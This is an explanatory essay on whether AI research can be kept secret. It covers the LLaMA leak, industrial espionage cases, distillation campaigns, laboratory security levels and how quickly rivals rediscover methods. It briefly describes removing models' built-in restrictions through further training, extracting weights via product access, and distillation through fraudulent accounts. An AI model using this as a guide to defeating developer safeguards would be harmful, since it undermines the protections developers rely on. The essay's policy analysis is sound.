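A preprint carries a public date, so researchers can prove they were first without waiting for a journal. Joliot had worried about establishing priority in 1939. Sharing code also makes it easier for others to check a result and build on it. In an earlier experiment that Coakley and colleagues draw on, independent researchers reproduced 6 of 7 papers that shared both code and data, but only 5 of 15 that shared data alone. Coakley and colleagues apply those rates to the whole field and estimate that the number of reproducible papers rose from about 305 in 2014 to about 7,265 in 2024. The samples behind the rates are tiny, but the direction is plausible. Competing laboratories abroad can also use the shared code.

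Four of the five conferences introduced checklists with questions about authors' code and data. Sharing was already rising, and the checklists did not measurably speed it up. Researchers seem to share mainly out of habit and self-interest, so a government could not make the field secret just by changing the conferences' rules.

Far fewer people can use frontier research than can read it. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a "compute divide" between the few institutions that can afford large-scale experiments and everyone else. It also notes that companies may release code and weights but withhold the training data. Others can then run and adapt the model but cannot rebuild it from scratch.

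The compute divide could narrow if developers found cheaper ways to improve their models. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, argued that many more companies would reach the frontier if progress came to depend less on ever larger pretraining runs. More readers could then use a published method. For now, the divide protects a state mainly against small competitors, and the United States and China both have companies that can apply published methods.

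### The LLaMA leak

In February 2023 Meta, the owner of Facebook, announced LLaMA, a family of language models. The company tried a middle way between secrecy and open release. According to CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, Meta gave the weights only to researchers it approved case by case. The largest version had 65 billion weights. *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the family beat GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, on all twenty tasks in a set of tests.

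Meta began taking requests on 24 February. A week later someone posted a BitTorrent link to the whole package on 4chan, an anonymous message board. BitTorrent users send pieces of a file to each other as they download it, so there is no central server to switch off. Someone also proposed adding the link to Meta's own page on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. By 4 March, as gHacks' *Brace for impact* reported, a user had the smallest version running in about 22 gigabytes of graphics memory, which was within the capacity of a high-end gaming card.

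Users also put copies on GitHub and Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Meta sent takedown requests, but these could remove the files only from sites that complied. At two bytes per weight, the largest model took up about 130 gigabytes, which someone with a one-gigabit connection could download in 17 minutes.

Meta's plan depended on every recipient following the licence terms. If each recipient independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking the file, the chance that none of ten recipients leaks it is 0.999<sup>10</sup>, or 99%. With a thousand recipients, it is 0.999<sup>1000</sup>, or 37%. The same calculation applies to a secret report on paper, but a leaked report might reach one foreign embassy, whereas LLaMA became available to anyone with an internet connection.

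The leak of Meta's weights is weaker evidence about weights that a company never hands out, such as those of OpenAI's leading models. Meta had sent the complete file to outsiders, so nobody had to break into its servers.

### Why a release cannot be undone

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can correct it, withdraw it or close a customer's account. Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer cannot correct or withdraw their copies, or cut off their access. It can change the licence or delete the original page, but the copies keep working, and users can remove built-in restrictions through further training. This is true whether the weights leaked or the developer offered them for anyone to download, as with an open-weight model.

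Publishing a method online is as final as it was on paper, but digital distribution leaves less time to reconsider. In 1939 an editor could hold a paper for weeks while only a few copies of the manuscript existed. A preprint may have readers on several continents within hours.

An openly released model becomes less valuable over time. LLaMA was close to the frontier in early 2023 and is now far behind it. A state cannot take back an open release, but it may regain its advantage if its own laboratories advance faster than the people using the old model.

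### Leading laboratories publish less

Frontier AI companies became more guarded about publishing while academic research was becoming more open. In 2022 DeepMind produced 12% of the world's most-cited AI papers, according to figures in Sifted. By April 2025 the company, now called Google DeepMind, had introduced stricter vetting and more bureaucracy before publication, according to a Financial Times report based on accounts from seven current and former scientists. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) summarises the report. An extract in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) adds that the company now held "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. One researcher told the newspaper, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now."

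A six-month delay is short by the standards of paper-era secrecy, but it gives some advantage in AI. If the compute needed for a given result halves every eight months, a competitor six months behind on methods needs 2<sup>6/8</sup>, or about 1.7, times as much compute. If the requirement falls tenfold a year, the competitor needs about 3.2 times as much. Both figures are upper limits because they assume that all progress comes from the delayed papers and that the competitor discovers nothing itself.

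Conference records are consistent with this. Coakley and colleagues found that the share of papers with an industry author peaked between 2018 and 2021 and then fell. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025), which looked at funding rather than authorship, also found a decline after 2020 and suggests that companies were moving to quicker and cheaper outlets. The total number of papers was growing fast, so a falling share does not necessarily mean that companies published fewer. The papers they still published were at least as well documented as academic ones, perhaps because companies now publish mostly what no longer gives them a competitive advantage.

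John Ioannidis, who studies scientific practice at Stanford, and his team looked at all 317 private AI companies that had been worth more than $1 billion at some point between 1998 and 2025. 许 (2026), in *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文*, a report for China Science Daily, gives their results:

- More than half of the companies had never taken a leading role in a paper or preprint.
- Together they produced about one in a thousand of the AI papers published in 2025.
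- OpenAI accounted for nearly 40% of all citations in the sample. Yet only 8 of its roughly 4,500 employees had published five or more papers that met the study's criteria.

These counts leave out blog posts and technical reports, where many AI companies now describe their work. They also leave out Google and Meta, which are publicly traded. They show that the start-ups publish little, but not that they used to publish more. The report's explanation of the motive is more useful. A drug company can publish a discovery and still profit from it through a patent. Google patented parts of the transformer, but according to a researcher whom 许 quotes, nobody pays Google to use it.

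*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored thirteen developers on how much they disclose about their models, from training data to effects on society. The average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. Part of the fall may come from changes to the indicators and the addition of companies such as xAI, which scored 14. But scores also fell at developers that appeared in both years: Meta lost 29 points, OpenAI 14, Google 6 and Anthropic 5. Some companies stopped disclosing information they had previously shared, including AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer that reported its training compute and energy use in 2024 but withheld both in 2025.

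Companies have also tried to limit what others reveal about them. Reuters found that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators may publish because they worried about trade secrets, according to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026). Safety is another reason to withhold models, and outsiders can learn much less about a model they cannot use. In November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that staff at both companies had doubts about releasing their newest models at all.

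A foreign laboratory can now get more working code from universities than ever, but less from the companies whose methods it most wants. It is also easier to notice when papers are being withheld. Flyorov had to leaf through journals to discover that nuclear physics had disappeared from them, but anyone can now search a publication database for well-known researchers who have stopped publishing.

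### What the owner of a file can control

A model's size can also help its owner protect it. If the servers that hold a one-terabyte model can send out only one megabit per second in total, copying it takes 8 million seconds, or about three months, while sending the transformer's equation would take about a thousandth of a second. A thief might halve the model's copying time by rounding each weight to half a byte, with some loss of quality, but the owner would still have weeks to notice.

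A company cannot secure algorithmic insights as tightly as weights, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list ways to protect such insights that have no close equivalent for paper documents. An operating system can block users from copying files with a certain label, software can flag an employee who suddenly opens unusual documents, and some copies can delete themselves after a set time. In 1945 a sign-out sheet could show that Fuchs had borrowed a report, but not that he had copied it out by hand.

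Selling access to a model without releasing its weights may help secrecy most, because it lets a company profit from a secret while keeping it. IBM did something similar with DES. An AI company can use a secret training method in a product with hundreds of millions of users, who see only the model's answers. Competitors can still learn something from those answers through distillation, and the company's own staff still know the method.

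Logs help less after a leak. They may identify the person responsible, and the prospect of being identified may deter others. Quickly catching someone who took a secret paper report could also keep it secret if he still had the only copy, but catching a leaker can't make a file secret again after thousands of people have downloaded it.

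## How do AI research secrets leak, and what does it cost to stop them?

An AI secret can leave a laboratory as a file, in an employee's memory or through the answers a commercial product gives. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues held a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 to find out which of these routes a thief could realistically use. Ten experts attended, another ten sent in written assessments, and eight gave longer interviews. They rated how well each method of theft would work for attackers at five levels of strength, from an amateur with $1,000 and a few days to a state-backed team of a thousand specialists with $1 billion and several years.

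The researchers listed 44 methods in nine categories. They took 38 from an earlier RAND study of model weights and added six that matter mainly for insights. Five of the six involve people who talk, change jobs or work where someone can watch or listen.

Several methods seemed highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs. Attackers can exploit exposed passwords, systems set up wrongly, staff who believe a stranger's story, and former employees who talk. These methods need little skill because they depend on the defender's mistakes. The experts worried most about human intelligence, which covers both spies and employees who reveal information by accident.

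These ratings are opinions, and nobody can check them against a full count of thefts, because victims rarely go public. Most of the twenty experts worked in security, and only one took part as a specialist in AI research, so the group probably knew more about how thieves operate than about how much a given rule slows a research team.

### Six ways out

Most of the 44 methods belong to one of six broad routes:

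- **Conversation.** Researchers discuss their work at conferences, at parties and online, often without realising that a detail is secret. An intelligence officer can steer such a chat without arousing suspicion.
- **Job moves.** People who join a competitor take their knowledge with them. A confidentiality agreement may discourage them from using it, but some do not even recognise which parts of what they know are secret.
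- **Recruited insiders.** A foreign service can win over an employee with money, ideology, romance or threats. It can also train someone in advance and help that person get hired.
- **Intrusion.** Attackers break into a network or a building, or plant a listening device.
- **Suppliers.** AI laboratories build on software written by outsiders, so an attacker can tamper with that software instead. The experts thought this feasible for almost anyone, whereas tampering with hardware takes far more resources.
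- **The product.** Anyone who can use a model can learn something about it from its answers. Researchers have even worked out some of the weights of OpenAI models through ordinary customer access.

Some of these routes would be nearly useless for stealing weights. In 1945 the Soviet Union gave the US embassy in Moscow a carved wooden seal with a microphone inside. The Americans did not find the microphone until 1952. A bug like that could never transmit a trillion weights, but it could pick up an explanation of how to train a better model.

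The laboratories' own AI tools can also leak secrets. A coding assistant that can search all of a company's code may accidentally reveal a secret technique to an employee who doesn't have permission to see it.

### A break-in at OpenAI

Early in 2023, an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and copied details about the design of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. The intruder did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told the staff and the board that April. They did not tell the public or the FBI, because no customer data was stolen and they believed the intruder was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. The New York Times first reported the breach in July 2024.

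An intruder stole research insights from OpenAI, but no model weights, by getting into an ordinary messaging system where researchers discussed their work. There is no public evidence that a competitor used what the intruder took. But outsiders learned of the theft only through the press, more than a year later, so other laboratories may well have had break-ins that outsiders don't know about.

### The engineer who copied Google's files

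Linwei Ding's theft from Google is the best documented because it went to trial. Ding, a Chinese software engineer, joined Google in 2019. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he copied more than two thousand pages of confidential material to a personal account between May 2022 and April 2023. During that time he discussed becoming chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, then began founding his own. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and adapting Google's technology. He downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023 and resigned less than two weeks later.

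The files described Google's AI chips, the network hardware that connects them, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one machine. They mostly explained how to build a computer for training models, and said much less about how to design the models. A thief would have needed a chip supply and a large engineering team to use them. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026) reports the defence's argument that Ding never used, transferred or tried to sell the files.

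In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions on 20 August because prosecutors had not proved that Ding intended to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The theft convictions stood. The judge found the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

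On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison. Ding must also pay Google nearly $190,000 and spend two years under supervision after his release (Miller 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). In October the US government sanctioned five Chinese entities linked to him (Hess 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

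If the judge was right that Ding was a feeble thief, the case is worrying for Google, because he still copied files for eleven months and took a fifth as many pages as all the Soviet spies in the Manhattan Project. Chhabria did not sentence him until more than three years after the main thefts, by which time much of what the files described was probably out of date. The prospect of prison may still deter other employees, but it did not protect these secrets.

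### Learning from a rival's answers

Distillation needs no insider and no break-in. A developer sends a large number of questions to a stronger model, the "teacher", and collects its answers. It then trains its own model, the "student", to make those answers more likely. For each answer, training reduces the quantity

Loss = −Σ log P(next word | question and answer so far)

where P is the probability that the student gives to the word that the teacher actually wrote, and the sum runs over all the words in the answer. The loss is zero if the student would have been certain to write the same answer. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. The quarrel is about companies that do it to a competitor's model without permission.

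DeepSeek has shown how much the method can transfer. In January 2025 it used its reasoning model R1 to produce most of a set of about 800,000 worked examples, then trained a much smaller model on them. The small model solved 72.6% of the problems in an American school mathematics competition. When DeepSeek instead trained the same small model through a long course of reinforcement learning, in which it had to discover good reasoning by trial and error, the model solved only 47%.

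DeepSeek, however, was copying its own model and could read all of its reasoning. Companies that sell access to reasoning models often show customers only a summary of the reasoning, partly to make distillation harder. A student model also learns best in the areas that the questions cover, and it needs to be capable already. In 2023 Arnav Gudibande and colleagues at Berkeley trained small models on ChatGPT's answers and found that they picked up its confident style but little of its factual knowledge.

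Distillation also does not reveal most of what a state would call research secrets. The teacher model's answers do not include its code, its training data or its developer's failed experiments, and they give few hints about how the developer will build the next model. A company that relies on distillation can get close to a released model's performance at low cost, but it has to wait for each release before it can start copying.

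American companies accuse Chinese ones of distilling their models on a huge scale. OpenAI accused DeepSeek in early 2025. A year later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of holding over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic детально описує кампанії кібершпигунства від Alibaba, Moonshot AI та DeepSeek*, writes that Anthropic reported nearly 200 million exchanges in five campaigns in September 2026. It attributed 151 million of them, all between May and July, to Alibaba. Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, reports that OpenAI made a similar accusation against Moonshot on 30 September.

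The US government now takes the companies' side. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), by the NSA, the FBI and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA, accuses six Chinese developers of such campaigns and says their government probably knew. It calls distillation the core of the developers' strategy and "not merely a supplement".

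That claim seems too strong if it refers to most of the training. If each of Anthropic's 200 million exchanges produced an answer of 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), the total would be 200 billion tokens. DeepSeek trained the base model behind R1 on 14.8 trillion, about 74 times as many. Distillation could still be the core of post-training, where a small amount of very good data makes a big difference. Some of the agencies' details are also doubtful. They list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train V3 and R1, but OpenAI released GPT-5 more than six months after R1. They may have been thinking of later versions of the two models.

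Chinese commentators dispute the motives more than the facts. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), published in the state-run Global Times, quotes Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese AI company SenseTime. Tian calls distillation a common technique and accuses Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder". Anthropic agrees that the technique is common. Outsiders cannot check who was behind the accounts because Anthropic, which competes with the accused, holds the records. But three accusers have separate information, so large-scale distillation probably took place, whatever the exact numbers.

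A company can make distillation more expensive. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise developers to look for suspicious patterns of use, share their findings with other developers, and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected copiers. But a paying customer who is wrongly suspected also gets worse answers. The only complete protection is to keep the model off the market and give up the revenue that funds the research.

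### Five levels of protection

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe five levels of security for insights, each meant to stop one of the five classes of attacker. The levels are cumulative, so a laboratory at level 4 also does everything required at levels 1 to 3. A company can choose a different level for its weights than for its insights.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Main changes at the laboratory |
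|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur with up to $1,000 and several days | Basic precautions such as two-step logins and encrypted disks, plus software that watches for intruders |
| 2 | A professional hacker with up to $10,000 and several weeks | Teams share sensitive research only with colleagues who need it; staff get security training, and leavers follow a set exit procedure |
| 3 | Ten professionals with up to $1 million and several months, or a disloyal employee | Formal compartments with code words and their own confidentiality agreements; monitoring for unusual behaviour; no personal devices for research |
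| 4 | A hundred specialists with state support, up to $10 million and a year | Sensitive work on networks cut off from the internet, in shielded rooms; rules on travel, relationships and social media |
| 5 | A thousand specialists with state support, up to $1 billion and several years | Government-style vetting, isolated buildings, no remote work on insights and housing on site |

Levels 1 and 2 cost little, and most frontier companies may already meet them. Level 3 has a noticeable cost, but its measures are familiar from defence contractors. It is the first level designed to stop someone like Ding, since it includes checks on employees' behaviour and software that blocks suspicious file transfers.

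From level 3 upwards, compartmentalisation provides most of the protection. Suppose a thousand researchers all know a laboratory's ten best insights, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking everything they know in a given year. The chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − 0.999<sup>1000</sup>, or 63%, and any such leak exposes all ten insights. If the laboratory instead divides the researchers into ten groups of a hundred and tells each group a different insight, a leak somewhere is just as likely, but the chance of losing any particular insight falls to 1 − 0.999<sup>100</sup>, or 9.5%.

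Dividing researchers into separate groups also keeps apart people who could have helped each other. A thousand researchers can form 499,500 pairs, but ten separate groups of a hundred can form only 49,500, so the laboratory rules out about nine-tenths of the conversations its staff could have had about these insights. Oppenheimer refused to give up such conversations for secrecy at Los Alamos.

At level 4 the rules start to affect private life. Researchers must tell the company about their relationships, follow strict rules on foreign travel and get approval for publications and social media posts. They can work remotely only from approved fixed locations. They pass a biometric check to enter sensitive areas and are screened when they leave. Opening the most sensitive material takes at least two people. Researchers must also take holidays, because a colleague who fills in may notice something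 odd. They cannot use an AI coding assistant that runs on another company's servers. This ban would hurt smaller companies more, because a frontier developer can run its own model in-house.

Level 4 also includes giving each group a different version of some false information, so that a leaked version shows which group it came from. This may work well on spies, but it could be awkward in research, where colleagues might build on the false information.

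Level 5 resembles a wartime weapons laboratory. Researchers need a government clearance or something equivalent. They do all work on protected insights at approved sites that have living quarters. They also face travel limits like those China already places on some of its AI researchers. Nobody may belong to more than one of the most sensitive compartments. The rules allow no exceptions, even when a system breaks down and the person who could fix it is in another compartment. Each compartment may need its own building and suppliers.

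Even a level 5 laboratory might not keep out the strongest states. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say only that it "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most of their top-priority operations. Arranging the buildings and vetting can also take years, so a company that waits until it has a secret worth this much protection will start too late.

### The case for locking down the laboratories

After the 2023 break-in, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher at OpenAI at the time, wrote to the board that the company was doing too little to stop Chinese spies. OpenAI dismissed him in 2024, saying he had leaked other information, which he disputed. That June he argued publicly that American laboratories were in effect giving their most important secrets to China, and that only a security programme run with the government could stop it.

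His argument depends on the value of a lead in algorithms. He assumed that better methods cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about 3.2 each year. On that assumption, a country with a two-year lead gets about ten times as much out of each chip (3.2 × 3.2), and one with a four-year lead gets about a hundred times as much. He guessed that export controls on chips raise China's costs about threefold. On those figures, the United States was accepting large commercial losses to keep chips from China while giving away a lead in algorithms that was worth more.

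Aschenbrenner thought laboratories could keep their secrets. Only a few dozen people at each laboratory need to know exactly how an important technique works, and a company could vet and watch a group that small. Wall Street trading firms already protect strategies that an employee could explain to a competitor in an hour.

He also answered the complaint that security slows research down. If only one company accepts a 10% slowdown, it falls behind its competitors, so none will do it voluntarily. But a country is better off if all its companies do, because progress at 90% speed that rival countries can't copy is worth more than full-speed progress that they copy immediately.

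This last argument is sound only if rivals depend heavily on leaks. Suppose a rival that received no leaks would still progress at 80% of the leader's normal speed. If perfect security slows the leader by 10%, the lead grows by a tenth of a year each year. If security slows the leader by 20%, the lead stops growing, and at 30% the rival starts to catch up. Nobody has published a good estimate of how much level 4 or 5 security would slow an AI laboratory. The RAND experts mostly agreed that strong security was necessary and very costly, but disagreed about whether it was worth the cost.

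Aschenbrenner predicted that the United States would leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months, a period that ended in June 2026. Chinese laboratories stayed close behind American ones, but the publicly documented help they received came largely from open publication and distillation. Vetting staff and shielding rooms would not have stopped either one. His prediction may still have come true, because successful spying leaves no public record.

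Secrecy also makes recruitment harder. AI researchers can choose between employers, and many care about publishing. A former employee of Google DeepMind told the Financial Times in 2025 that being unable to publish can kill a researcher's career. Trading firms address this problem with very high pay and contracts that keep departing employees from joining a competitor for a year or more. AI companies can match the pay, but most American ones are in California, where courts do not enforce such contracts.

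Vetting would affect foreign staff most. MacroPolo, an American think tank, found that 38% of the leading AI researchers at US institutions in 2022 had earned their first degree in China, slightly more than in the United States. The US government normally gives security clearances only to citizens. If a level 5 project applied that rule, it would lose a large part of its workforce, and some of them would go to work for the rivals it was trying to keep out.

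Nationality is an unreliable test of loyalty. A ban on foreigners would have kept Fuchs out of the Manhattan Project, but also Fermi and Szilard. It would not have stopped Ted Hall, who was born in New York.

Levels 1 to 3 look worth having for any frontier laboratory, since they close the routes that even an amateur can use and cost relatively little. Levels 4 and 5 make sense only for the few insights that would stay valuable for years if nobody leaked them. Aschenbrenner's few dozen people would be a reasonable place to start, provided that the secret can stay with them, which rules out any technique that hundreds of engineers need for their daily work.

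### When secrecy helps a research team

Secrecy does not always make researchers less inventive. Small, closed teams in American security agencies produced the first reconnaissance satellites and helped create the internet. In *Secret Innovation*, Joseph and Poznansky (2024) model a researcher and a manager in a government agency to determine whether such teams succeed because of secrecy or in spite of it.

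Suppose a researcher wants to run a pilot study of an idea that is risky but could be very valuable. If the pilot goes wrong, it could cause a scandal over wasted money or harm to people. In an open agency, the manager has to approve the pilot and so takes the blame. In a secret agency, the researcher can run it without telling the manager and ask for approval only once there is evidence that the idea works. The researcher then carries more of the risk, and the manager can truthfully say they didn't know.

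Secrecy can change the outcome by splitting the political harm between the two people, even if the total stays the same. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the pilot has a one-in-ten chance of a result worth 30 points each to the researcher and the manager, so each expects to gain 3. The expected political harm is 4 points. In the open agency, the manager bears all of it and refuses, because 4 is more than 3. If secrecy splits the harm so that the researcher bears 2.5 and the manager 1.5, both expect a net gain and the pilot goes forward.

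The researcher will therefore hide the pilot even from a manager who wants exactly the same things. The manager will choose not to look, even if looking would take no effort and reveal everything, because a manager who knows about the pilot is responsible for it again and has to stop it.

Joseph and Poznansky illustrate the model with two CIA programmes of the early Cold War: CORONA, which developed the reconnaissance satellite, and MKULTRA, which sought a method of mind control. MKULTRA's exposure in the 1970s led to years of reforms. Secrecy protected both programmes from managers who might have stopped them, so the model explains why closed agencies produce bolder ideas, but it doesn't imply that those ideas are good.

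The model applies only partly to frontier AI. It concerns staff keeping their work secret from superiors, while RAND's levels are meant to keep out foreign spies. Measures against spies can make internal secrecy harder. At level 4, a company monitors its researchers closely and requires two people to open sensitive files, which makes an unauthorised pilot hard to hide. Private companies also worry less about political scandal than government agencies do, and investors already pay them to take risks. A government AI project would have more to gain from internal secrecy, at least while its experiments were small. To train a large model, a researcher would have to ask someone for thousands of chips.

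## How long before a rival finds the same thing?

A laboratory that stops every leak can still lose a secret through independent rediscovery, when a rival does the same research and gets the same result. GCHQ lost its monopoly on public-key encryption this way when Diffie and Hellman discovered the idea without any information from GCHQ.

Rediscovery comes sooner when rivals start from the same place, as AI laboratories mostly do. Their researchers read the same preprints and use much of the same software. They also get stuck at about the same time. Caputo relates that by early 2025 the latest big pretraining runs at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had reportedly been disappointing, and that some eminent researchers blamed a shortage of training data. This gave everyone at the frontier a reason to look for another way to improve models.

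Many people are also looking for the same advances. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests that thousands or tens of thousands of researchers could help advance frontier AI. By contrast, IBM kept differential cryptanalysis secret for sixteen years partly because few outsiders worked on breaking ciphers.

A rival can also save a lot of time just by learning that an approach works. Suppose a laboratory has ten promising ideas, only one of which works, and each takes a month to test. Testing them in random order, it will take five and a half months on average to find the right one. If a competitor's new product shows which idea to try first, the laboratory needs only one month, even if the competitor has not explained how to make the idea work.

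### From o1 to R1

OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, is the best-documented case in AI. The company announced it on 12 September 2024 and released a preview the same day. The announcement, *Learning to Reason with LLMs*, gave away several things:

- OpenAI had used reinforcement learning on a large scale to teach the model to work through a problem in a long "chain of thought" before answering.
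- The model's scores kept rising as OpenAI gave it more of this training, and also as it spent longer thinking about each question.
- o1 solved 74% of the problems in a mathematics competition for American school students. OpenAI's previous leading model, GPT-4o, solved 12%.
- A few complete examples showed what the model's reasoning looked like.

OpenAI did not reveal the model's size, its learning algorithm or the problems it was trained on. It showed customers only a summary of the model's reasoning, citing "competitive advantage" as one reason.

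Outsiders had to guess the rest. One popular guess was that a second model scored every step of the reasoning. Another was that o1 explored many branching lines of thought, as a chess program explores moves. DeepSeek tried both and could not get either to work well.

The method that did work was simpler. DeepSeek described it in a paper that came out with the weights of R1 on 20 January 2025. The developers gave their model problems whose answers a computer can check, mostly in mathematics and programming. The model wrote a group of solutions to each problem. A solution earned a reward r of 1 if its final answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. The training program then compared each solution with the others in its group:

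A = (r − average r of the group) ÷ standard deviation of r in the group

It adjusted the weights to make solutions with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. For instance, if 4 of 16 solutions are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right solution gets an A of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training strengthens whatever habits lead to right answers, such as checking a calculation twice, so nobody has to show the model how to reason.

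DeepSeek raised its base model's score on the same competition from 15.6% to 71% with this method alone. The finished R1, which also learned from some worked examples, reached 79.8%, about the same as the full version of o1.

DeepSeek seems to have developed most of the method itself. Its researchers had published the formula for comparing solutions in February 2024, seven months before OpenAI announced o1. Mark Chen, a research leader at OpenAI, wrote after R1's release that DeepSeek had "independently found some of the core ideas" behind o1. Another Chinese company, Moonshot, published a similar method in the same week as R1, and it also used neither step-by-step marking nor branching search.

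OpenAI nevertheless accused DeepSeek of distillation. When *Nature* published a revised version of the R1 paper in September 2025, DeepSeek said that it had not deliberately trained the model on OpenAI's answers. It conceded that the web pages in its base model's training data included text written by OpenAI's models, which might have helped indirectly. Outsiders cannot check the denial, but copying is a poor explanation for the jump from 15.6% to 71%, because the model learned only from its own attempts during that stage.

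DeepSeek showed a weaker preview in November 2024, ten weeks after OpenAI announced o1, and matched o1 in a little over four months. OpenAI had kept its secret for longer than that, since the press was already reporting in November 2023 on a secret project there called Q*, which many people take to be an ancestor of o1. Several rivals appeared in the four months after o1's release, after none had appeared during the previous ten months of rumours.

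OpenAI's demonstration probably helped, but so did better base models. Reinforcement learning of this kind works only if the base model can already solve some of the problems, because when all sixteen solutions to a problem are wrong, they get the same reward and the model learns nothing from them. DeepSeek released V3, the base model behind R1, in December 2024. Several laboratories had base models this capable at around the same time, and any of them might have found the method without the demonstration, though probably later.

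### A simple model of how long a secret lasts

A state can lose a secret through a leak or through rediscovery. Suppose that leaks happen at a constant rate of L a year and rediscovery at a constant rate of R a year. If the two are independent, the rates add up, and the expected life of the secret in years is

1 ÷ (L + R)

The leak rate, L, depends on how many people know the secret. If 500 people know and each leaks at a rate of 0.001 a year, L is 500 × 0.001, or 0.5. If only 50 people know, L is 0.05. The table gives the expected life of a secret for two values of R. All the numbers are illustrative.

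| Who knows | Rivals rediscover it quickly (R = 1) | Rivals rediscover it slowly (R = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 500 insiders | 8 months | 20 months |
| 50 insiders | 11 months | 80 months |
| Insiders who never leak | 12 months | 120 months |

Keeping a secret from nine-tenths of the staff protects it for only three more months if rivals rediscover it quickly, but for five more years if they rediscover it slowly. However good its security, a state cannot expect to keep a secret for longer than 1/R, the average time rivals take to find it themselves. It should therefore spend most on protecting the secrets rivals are least likely to rediscover, which may not be the most valuable ones today.

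History gives only a very rough idea of R. The three cryptographic secrets that outsiders rediscovered lasted about three and a half, six and sixteen years. Taken individually, these imply rates of about 0.29, 0.17 and 0.06 a year. DeepSeek needed about four months after the o1 announcement, a rate of about 3 a year. At that rate, cutting the number of insiders from 500 to 50 would extend the life of a secret by about two weeks.

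R also grows with the number of capable rivals. If four laboratories would each find a method at a rate of 0.25 a year, their combined rate is 1 a year. When the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, it noted that more and more Chinese companies were working at their country's frontier. A state worried about China therefore has to consider several research programmes, any of which could publish what it finds.

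The assumption of independence is the weakest part of the model. An employee who tells a friend only that a certain approach worked makes rediscovery more likely without giving away the secret. The rates also change over time. Rivals get better base models and more chips each year, so R probably rises as a secret gets older. The formula covers only the time until a rival has the idea, and the rival may then need months to train a model with it.

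In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016), the physicist David Robert Grimes used a related model, which covers only leaks by insiders, to estimate how long large conspiracies could stay hidden. From three conspiracies that had come to light, he calculated that each participant had at least a four-in-a-million chance of exposing the secret each year. At that minimum rate, 500 insiders would leak about once in 500 years. Rediscovery would then almost entirely determine how long the secret lasted. With R = 1, cutting the number of insiders from 500 to 50 would add less than a day of secrecy.

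Critics have objected that Grimes used only conspiracies that failed, which makes secrets look more fragile than they are. But he also based his lowest rate on the NSA surveillance that Edward Snowden exposed and counted all of the agency's roughly 30,000 staff as participants. Far fewer knew about it, so the true rate per person who knew was higher. Exposing a scandal to the public is also much rarer than changing jobs or talking too freely at a conference. The rate of 0.001 in the table is about 250 times Grimes's, and for an AI laboratory it may still be too low.

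### How far behind are the followers?

Nobody can observe R directly, so the nearest substitute is the gap between leading models and their followers. In one of the most careful estimates, CAISI (2026) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind the American frontier.

CAISI treats AI models like students who have sat different exams. It used 16 benchmarks and 35 models, and gave each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ. The chance that a model solves a task is then

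P = 1 ÷ (1 + e<sup>−(θ − δ)</sup>)

A computer finds the values of θ and δ that best fit all the results. CAISI converts ability into points, and every extra 200 points triples the odds of solving a given task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so if the DeepSeek model has an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time. CAISI drew one trend line through the best American models and another through the best Chinese ones, and measured how many months apart the two lines reached the same score.

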